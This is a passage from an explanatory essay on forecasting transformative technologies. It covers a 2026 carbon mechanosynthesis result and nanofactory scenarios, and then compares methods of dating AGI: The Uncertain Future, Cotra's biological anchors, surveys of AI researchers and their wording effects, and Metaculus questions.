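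*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's team placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. The tool is a three-legged, cage-shaped molecule with a carbon pair at its tip, protected by an iodine atom. The team fixes many of these molecules to one silicon surface and holds a hydrogen-coated silicon chip above them.

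A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds. A higher voltage strips the iodine from the tool. The team then sets the voltage to zero and repeatedly brings the tool and chip together, moving them 50 picometres closer each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. Once they are close enough, the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the team pulls the tool and chip apart, the carbon's bond to the tool breaks and the carbon stays on the chip.

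The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and also added pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers. Across 351 attempts in total, these gave the intended result 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time.

Smalley had asked whether anyone really thought they could do enzyme-like chemistry "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum". It seems they can for this reaction. Without liquid, an enzyme or a set of fingers, a simple motion towards the surface and back usually made the right bond. This is strong evidence against his claim that pushing molecules together will mostly give the wrong reaction. It is much weaker evidence about how long the list of workable reactions is, since both kinds of transfer use the same tool to add the same pair of atoms. The site also needs careful preparation, because the carbon pairs had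 ended up in a wide range of arrangements on bare silicon without a prepared pattern.

A factory is still very far off. If the four transfers succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake is about 70%. At a 93% success rate per step, a structure needing a hundred steps would come out right roughly once in a thousand tries, unless the team could repair errors. Drexler had promised millions of steps a second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. Cowie and colleagues stop to take an image after each deeper approach, and they identify the products mainly by comparing images with simulations.

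Future Timeline (2026) also reports that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that the work took place at 4 K (−269°C). Jones thought this sort of restriction would make the technology unimportant, but the first demonstration of a technique need not work under the conditions its users will eventually want. Moriarty's optimistic estimate of 30 years for small three-dimensional objects runs until about 2044, and short carbon chains on a surface are a step towards them.

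### Eight stories with one deadline

In 2007, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology took a different approach by setting a latest date for nanofactories and asking people to imagine what would happen around it. *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (IEET, 2007) describes a first group of a dozen experts from four countries. According to the Center's *Nano Tomorrows*, the project grew to more than 50 people from six continents, who met over several months by teleconference and online chat and wrote in shared documents. The organisers gave them one guideline, to expect nanofactories no later than 2022, and the participants produced eight scenarios.

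The scenarios differ in the world in which the technology might appear. Nanowerk's *Nano Tomorrows*, an overview of the series, mentions pandemics, climate crises and international conflicts. One scenario is about secret military development and another about a presidential commission. The Center said that the stories were not predictions, and it gave none of them a probability. It wanted readers to compare them and look for policies that would work in several, since a response that works well in one could be dangerous in another. A list of dates doesn't allow this comparison, and a single dated story such as AI 2027, a later scenario about artificial intelligence, allows it only if someone writes alternatives.

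The Foresight Institute's *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities* predicted that readers would find the dates too early, and advised them to insert their own and keep reading. This is good advice for someone who thinks a nanofactory will take 40 years, as long as the events in the story don't depend on the politics of 2009, but it doesn't help someone who agrees with Smalley that a nanofactory isn't feasible. All eight stories were written under a guideline that took feasibility as given, so the differences between them can't be read as the range of expert opinion on that question.

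One group came close to ignoring the guideline. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *A Goal Postponed*, there is a complete blueprint for a nanofactory in 2022, but nobody has built one, although no law of physics prevents it. Researchers learn to build large, precise molecular structures by simpler methods, which are so useful that interest in the original goal fades. Officials start calling the simpler methods "molecular manufacturing". The few people still trying to build with diamond can't raise money, which slows their work, and the slow progress makes it even harder to raise money.

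The story gives a cause for delay, which a list of dates would not show. It also describes a future in which forecasters could not agree on who had been right. By 2015, officials and science writers in the story are already applying the old names to the new methods, so an expert who had predicted 2015 could claim to have been right, while Drexler, using his own definition, would still be waiting for the technology.

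Although the story was supposed to be about delay, its writers were too optimistic about the laboratory work. In the story, the diamond researchers are placing carbon atoms precisely by 2012. The CBN paper reported placing carbon on silicon in 2026, 14 years later. Its co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had long argued for building diamond by mechanosynthesis. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the experiments back to more than two decades of theoretical work, some of it theirs.

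## Models that split a date into separate beliefs

The nanofactory stories were not assigned probabilities. At about the same time, a group at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit, was building a website where people entered probabilities and little else. According to the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Uncertain Future*, the group did most of the work in the summer of 2008 and announced the release in December 2009.

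In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the site The Uncertain Future as an alternative to forecasts that tell a single detailed story. They argued that even experts put too much confidence in a future they can easily picture, and that the best-known futurists each pictured only one. They proposed breaking a date into separate beliefs, asking for a probability distribution on each, and combining the distributions by computer.

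### The Uncertain Future

*Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the introduction to the website The Uncertain Future, divides the question of when human-level AI will arrive into four parts. Users said how likely it was that such AI is possible in principle, and how long it would take if business went on as usual. They then considered what would happen if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupted the research, or if enhancing human brains sped it up. The first part separates doubt about whether AGI will ever happen, like Carla's, from beliefs about timing.

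Users could change the numbers but not the structure. Rayhawk and colleagues had decided in advance which variables affect which, using a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose probabilities show how strong each effect is. For AI that copies the human brain, the site's technical page *A5 Math* gives a simplified version:

$$P(\text{AI by year } t) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{enough hardware by } t) \times P(\text{enough knowledge by } t).$$

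There is enough hardware once the best-funded project's budget can buy more computing power than is needed to simulate a brain. The user supplied lognormal distributions for the budget and for the computing power needed. Computing power per dollar rose exponentially and then flattened at a level that depended on when the user expected Moore's law to end. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an inexpensive chip doubles about every two years.

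Rayhawk and colleagues found that many users' favourite storyline had less than a 50% chance of happening by their own estimates. Suppose Ben is 90% sure that AI is possible and 80% sure that his range for the brain's computing power is right. He is also 70% sure of each of three other beliefs, that Moore's law will last until 2030, that neuroscience will be ready by 2045, and that no catastrophe will intervene. He thinks each part of his story is likely, but if the parts are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 25%. The other 75% covers every future in which something goes differently, including some in which AI arrives sooner, so it is not the probability that AI never arrives.

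They also claimed that two users who disagree about AI can find which components they disagree on and discuss those. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that people who can only repeat their overall impressions to each other tend to make no progress.

The brain's computing power shows how this could work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. By October 2024, 122 people had answered Anthony's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?*, and their combined forecast had lower and upper quartiles of 6.8 × 10¹⁴ and 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

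If Ana believes the lower quartile and Ben the upper, his figure is about 63,000 times hers, or nearly 16 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and hardware is the only constraint, Ben's date is 32 years later than Ana's. That would explain most of the 35-year gap between their medians and give them a much narrower question to investigate than the date of AGI. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) investigated that question by consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods of estimation.

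The 32-year gap also depends on the simplified model's assumption that the project's budget, though uncertain, never changes. A user who expected companies to spend far more each year couldn't enter that belief. If Ana and Ben agreed that growing budgets and falling prices together would multiply the available computation by 3.6 each year, the same disagreement about the brain would separate their dates by only 9 years.

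The site's creators also admitted to a different weakness, that they had treated the user's uncertainties as independent. If Ana gives sufficient hardware and sufficient knowledge each a 50% chance of being ready by a certain year, and the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that both will be ready and a 25% chance that neither will. But both may depend on how finely one has to copy the neurons. If they depend on nothing else, they succeed or fail together, and each of those chances rises to 50%. Two people could therefore enter identical answers and still disagree by a factor of two about the chance of AI by that year, without the site showing why. Sandberg's 2014 model of when brain emulation will arrive used a similar list of conditions, but treated them as partly dependent for this reason.

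### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy is narrower. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when someone could afford the computation to train transformative AI. Cotra treated computation as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this replaces a vague question about progress with a measurable quantity. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

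Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". The lowest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times GPT-3's total. The highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, which Cotra put at 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations a second.

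Her more central anchors describe an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The training cost is roughly

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples.

The middle term, the horizon length, is how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while running a business project may take a year. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the training compute by about 30 million.

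Cotra then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, giving them 90% of the weight in total and keeping 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This gave her a probability distribution for the computation needed with 2020 algorithms.

The remaining steps compare that requirement with the computation developers could afford. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, while cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the computation a developer can buy. Each possible requirement therefore corresponds to the year when developers could first afford to meet it, and the weights on the requirements become probabilities for those years. Cotra's median was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten.

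### Turning orders of magnitude into years

Improvements in algorithms and increases in available computation can be combined into one growth rate, the growth of effective computation. If effective computation grows by a factor $g$ each year, and Ben thinks AGI needs $k$ times as much as Ana does, his date is later than hers by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\log k}{\log g}\ \text{years}.$$

A thousandfold disagreement therefore means a delay of about 4 years if computation grows fivefold a year, and about 20 years if it doubles every two years. The table gives the delay for disagreements of other sizes and for other growth rates.

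| Growth | Gap of 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 trillion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 7 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| 3.6 times a year | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 5 times a year | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 9 years | 17 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 6 years | 12 years |

A disagreement about the requirement adds the same number of years however long the wait is, while a disagreement about the growth rate multiplies the wait. Someone who expects growth of 3.6 times a year predicts a wait about 1.85 times as long as someone who expects 10.7 times, whether the required increase is a thousandfold or a trillionfold. Disagreement about growth rates would produce the pattern Gordon and Helmer found in 1964, where disagreement grew in proportion to the wait, though their panels may have disagreed for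 other reasons.

Running the formula backwards shows whether a disagreement about computation could explain the gap between two dates. Ana's and Ben's dates are 35 years apart. If they both expect growth of 10.7 times a year and disagree only about how much computation AGI needs, Ben's estimate must be 10³⁶ times Ana's. Published estimates for the brain differ by a factor of only 10¹⁶. Ana and Ben almost certainly disagree about something else, such as whether the growth will last or whether more computation will produce AGI at all.

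### The inputs after five years

Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's inputs with data for 2020–2025, using John Crox's assessment of a later version of her model. Cotra was close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates that they became three times as efficient each year.

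Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly improve the efficiency of a system that nobody has built. She assumed 30% a year, a halving time of about 32 months. Epoch AI's figure implies a halving time of less than 8 months, so progress was about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found and about four times as fast as Cotra had assumed.

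Later research suggests that the study was a poor guide because matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard ones. Cotra had warned readers that she had thought less about algorithmic progress than about her other three main components.

In total, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a log scale, about three quarters of that gap comes from algorithms. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth needed from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take 22 years at the expected rate, until about 2042, and 12 years at the observed rate, until about 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

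Crox did the calculation properly with Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Davidson had allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then entered Epoch AI's figures, which moved the median to 2030. Of the 23-year shift, about ten years came from changing the model's structure and about thirteen from changing its inputs.

Astral Codex Ten treats the 2030 result as a success for the method because it matches what many forecasters now expect. But those forecasters may have used the same data, and their agreement doesn't show that the date is right. The errors in the growth rates are better established because they can be found before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computation now generally have central estimates in the 2030s.

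The evidence on horizon length is harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted as the time a skilled person needs for them. By May 2026 the figure for the best model was at least 16 hours. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the anchor with a horizon of seconds must be wrong, because models passed that length long ago without becoming AGI.

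But METR measures the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example. Developers trained these models largely to predict the next piece of text, yet the models can finish work that takes people hours. This suggests that training on short examples may produce more capable models than Cotra's longer-horizon anchors assume.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice between horizons hardly matters across twelve orders of magnitude, since removing all but a middle anchor barely changes the result. The choice does matter to someone who rejects the middle anchor, because horizons of a second and a year are 7.5 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take more than 13 years to cover at the growth Cotra expected.

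### Disputes that the inputs can't express

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, rejected Cotra's whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find new approaches that no one could sensibly call gains in efficiency. An inventor in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by using the methods of the time more efficiently. He also thought if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then.

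Astral Codex Ten judged that no such break had occurred by early 2026. The closest candidate was the arrival around 2024 of models that do more computation before they answer, but the main trends continued even then. Yudkowsky was probably right that Cotra's date was too late, but the development he gave as his reason hasn't happened so far.

Yudkowsky could have gotten an earlier date from her model by entering faster algorithmic progress. He would then have appeared to agree with someone who expected existing methods to improve steadily and quickly.

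A sceptic like Yann LeCun has a similar problem. If language models are the wrong route to AGI, no amount of computation will get them there, but the model accepts only quantities as inputs. The sceptic could put more weight on the anchors being too low, but this would record a disagreement about the route to AGI as one about how much computation it needs. The Uncertain Future handled this somewhat better, because a user could enter a late date for the necessary knowledge however cheap the hardware became.

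Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even when they use the same definitions. Splitting a forecast into inputs helps when such people disagree about an input's value, but it may mislead them when they disagree about which inputs matter, because an agreed list makes the rest of their disagreement hard to see.

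Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's conclusion followed almost entirely from assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually be able to afford even a rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no asteroid hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the threshold is reached. This is partly fair, but an end to cheap growth in computation is much more likely than an asteroid strike. Nostalgebraist's more general complaint was that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress supports this.

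Cotra's calculation leaves out many obstacles. A developer might be able to afford the training run but lack suitable data, or a government might forbid it. Her date is for when the training run becomes affordable, so it can be right even if AGI arrives much later. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the model for limiting the plausible range of dates rather than for its median.

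Cotra's model did not do especially well at the early end, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a likely cause: Cotra used single values for important growth rates and left out her uncertainty about them. She had given readers tools for changing the numbers, but they had to know which one to change. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential models by changing each input and publishing how much the answer changes.

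The growth rate is still the input to test first, because spending can't rise several-fold a year indefinitely. If effective computation keeps growing by 10.7 times a year from 2020, developers gain the same twelve orders of magnitude by about 2032. If growth slows at the start of 2030 to a doubling every two years, the remaining 1.7 orders of magnitude take another 11 years, until 2041. Two people who agree on every measurement up to 2026 can therefore give dates nine years apart because they disagree about what investors will do after 2030.

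## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of how the question is put

Cotra's model calculates a date from a forecaster's other beliefs. In a survey, respondents give the date directly and decide for themselves what matters, so someone who doubts present methods can give a very late date or answer "never".

### Four groups and two averages

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or "never".

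The four groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. The first three columns of dates are medians.

| Group (replies) | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
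| AGI conferences (72 of 111) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek association (26 of 250) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most-cited authors (29 of 100) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All (170 of 549) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The two groups' median 50% dates are only eight years apart, which is surprising because people at the AGI conferences were committed to the goal of general AI, while many at the philosophy conference were critical of large claims about it. Some of the strongest critics may be missing from the results, though. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which is too few to tell whether non-respondents held different views.

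The overall mean is 41 years later than the median because answers could be centuries later than the median but no earlier than 2012. A few very late answers are enough to produce the gap. If 93% of those who named a year had said 2040 and the other 7%, about 11 people, had said 2650, the mean would be 2081 and the standard deviation 153 years, the same as in the survey. The real answers were more varied, but a mean of 2081 is compatible with nearly everyone expecting HLMI around 2040.

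The choice of average changes which group looks more optimistic. The AGI group's median estimate for HLMI was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median, but its mean estimate was a year later than theirs.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This makes little difference for the 50% date, where only 7 people ticked "never", but 28 did so for the 90% date. If those 28 answers are placed after every date, as Gordon and Helmer did in 1964, the median becomes the year on or before which 60% of the dated answers fall, instead of 50%. The median would then be later than 2075, and the mean could not be calculated.

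Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", more than four times the share who said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. Some may have misread the option, but if not, many people who saw no route to HLMI still gave a date for it. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

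Respondents to an earlier poll were far more doubtful. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The voters were different people, and the milestone was much more demanding than doing most jobs. "Never" was also one of only five choices, which may have made it easier to pick than a separate box next to a range of three thousand years.

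### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a larger survey four times. It uses the name HLMI for a much harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that meets Müller and Bostrom's definition could exist decades earlier, so the later date in the first AI Impacts survey is no evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic since 2013.

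AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round of the AI Impacts survey. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
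| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. AI Impacts published that survey round in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. In it, researchers gave the harder milestone almost the same date that Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given the easier one.

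Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the size of the shift varied substantially with the definition. But the forecast wait fell by about 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

This also helps explain why the dates for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved only one year earlier on average across the 32 identical questions in both surveys. Most of those dates were less than ten years away. Cutting 35% from a seven-year wait makes the date only about a year and a half earlier, after allowing for the later survey date. Researchers seem to have shortened all their waits by roughly similar proportions, so the most distant dates moved the most.

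A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the shift. AI Impacts recruited authors from two machine-learning conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023, but respondents from the new venues held opinions similar to those of the other respondents.

Low response rates are harder to dismiss. In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, gives a rate of 15% for the 2023 survey and suspects that researchers who worry little about AI's risks were less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare, but within any group the people who answered may still have held different views from those who didn't.

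Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too. Portfolio reports that these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts worded every timing question in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. Half were given probabilities and asked for years, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The other half were given periods of years and asked how likely the milestone was within each. Someone with a definite probability distribution could answer either version by reading points off the same curve.

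Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the 2023 answers before any curve fitting. These are the answers about HLMI:

| Question | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2–20 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7–50 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15–100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0–50% |
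| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4–75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10–95% |

People who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability typically put a 50% chance at 20 years. People who were asked for the probability within a given number of years typically gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got almost the same ratio, with 50% dates 17 and 34 years away. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, combines two halves of the sample whose answers differ by a factor of two because of the wording.

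The effect is just as clear for a single occupation. Asked how likely it was that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, the typical respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

The effect is much smaller for the full automation of labour, where one group's median answer reaches 10% at 40 years and the other's at 50 years.

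It is unclear which version better reflects what people believe. Someone offered 10, 20 and 40 years may take those as a sensible range and place the milestone within it. Asking for the year of a 50% chance may instead lead people to give the date they find easiest to imagine, without allowing for all the ways the milestone could be delayed. Both explanations are guesses, and they favor different versions.

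Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, closer to the 17 years from the fixed-probability question than to the 34 from the fixed-year question. This is only weak support for the 17-year figure, because the method considers one area at a time and ignores any change in the rate of progress.

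The nearer tasks offer a better test. AI Impacts asked about each of 39 tasks in both ways, so as tasks become feasible, someone can score the two versions against the same events. Applying the result to HLMI would still take some judgement, since a question that works well for an event five years away may not work for one 50 years away.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger and more puzzling. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would be left, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. But in 2023 the respondents' combined forecast put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and in the latest round the gap was 56 years.

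Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both definitions, so anyone who allowed for slow deployment had misread the question.

Two other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. AI Impacts told people answering about HLMI to assume that science continued without major disruption, but gave no such instruction for full automation. Before the full-automation question, it also asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every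 task" in the abstract. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap.

The two wording effects may make people who believe the same things give very different forecasts. Asking about years instead of probabilities doubled the forecast wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks multiplied the combined wait by nearly four. If the effects multiplied, two forecast waits would differ by a factor of almost eight, as much as Ana's and Ben's do.

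Articles that report the survey's dates usually give only one of them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the survey and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Reporting on a single question can cause similar problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, for example, drew criticism in 2025 for how it presented the framing of one question.

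### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three points, so Grace and colleagues fill in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's points. Like the lognormal, this distribution starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year, which makes the combined forecast a linear pool.

The fitted curve can misstate what a person said. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it represents any doubt about whether a milestone is possible as a very late date.

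When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. How he combined the curves mattered much more. One alternative to the mean is the median of everyone's probabilities for each year.

Ana, Ben and Carla give AGI a 76%, 8% and 6% chance of arriving within 10 years, so the mean is 30% and the median is 8%. Within 400 years, they give it almost 100%, 99% and 69%, so the mean is 89% and the median is 99%. Ben's probability lies between the other two at every date, so the median curve is the same as his. It starts below the mean because it doesn't reflect how confident Ana is, and finishes above the mean because it doesn't reflect Carla's doubt that AGI will ever arrive.

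Adamczewski found the same crossing pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four named occupations, with the most extreme case being full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gives probabilities near zero and another near 100%. Even for 2500, when a majority is almost certain, a substantial minority's lower estimates reduce the mean.

He also proposed treating tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question and combining the answers with equal weight. His recalculation of the published method gives 2110 for full automation instead of 2116.

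| Question and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. The 80% dates are even further apart. The 80% date of 2843 for full automation reflects a disagreement between two camps rather than a shared belief that progress will be very slow.

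Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median, which gives 2073, is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities given for each year or the years given for each probability. Taking the mean of the years doesn't work, because the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. A few people must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they meant "never".

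He also considered using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person gives a 10% chance and another gives 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. Changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers the ordinary mean only to about 5%, but it lowers the geometric mean from 3.2% to 1%. The method fails on these data because many respondents' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the combined result regardless of what the others answered.

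Individual forecasts vary widely around any of these curves. In Adamczewski's combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation at 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. The band containing 95% of individual curves covers almost the whole graph. The band on Grace and colleagues' graph is much narrower because it shows the uncertainty in their estimate of the average. They point out that it narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, not because the predictions had converged.

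Some of this spread comes from combining answers to differently worded questions, so it overstates how much people disagree. But answers to the same question also varied widely. About 15% of those asked to give years said the chance of HLMI would not reach 50% for at least 50 years, while the typical respondent put it at 90% by then. The RAND panels showed the same kind of overconfidence in 1964.

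### Laboratories and universities

A questionnaire records these differences but not the reasons for them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Of those interviewed, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The interviews were about AI that could automate AI research, a narrower milestone than HLMI.

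Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AGI through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

Where researchers work is only a rough guide to what they think. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. A professor saw the problem as an enormous search over ways of building and training models, and expected no obstacle given enough computing power.

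The interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Company researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and watched earlier objections fail. Academics mentioned decades of broken promises about AI and a culture that rewards criticism. One said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that companies need investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

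Some also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If that's right, agreement within a company is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company has partly selected people for their views. AI Impacts' dates would also be later partly because believers have left its sample.

The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues found ten of their participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and used the language model Claude to sort the transcripts into categories.

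One possible crux is the difference between having good research ideas and carrying them out. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, made this distinction, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Several suggested watching METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and one wanted to know when it would reach 40 hours. In May 2026, the best model was less than one and a half doublings short of that. But a model could finish a 40-hour programming task without having chosen a problem worth solving, so reaching 40 hours would not necessarily change the PhD student's mind.

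Some researchers who doubt that present methods are enough for AGI still think it is near or already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a 2026 poll in which the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Only about 4% thought AGI was impossible.

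## Open forecasting platforms and public bets

Survey respondents interpret the vague parts of a definition for themselves, and usually nobody scores their answers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, tries to fix both problems. It gives each question resolution criteria, which it compares to a legal contract, and scores forecasters once the outcome is known.

### Two definitions of general AI

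Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. The older one opened in January 2020. In its original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* asks for a single system that can:

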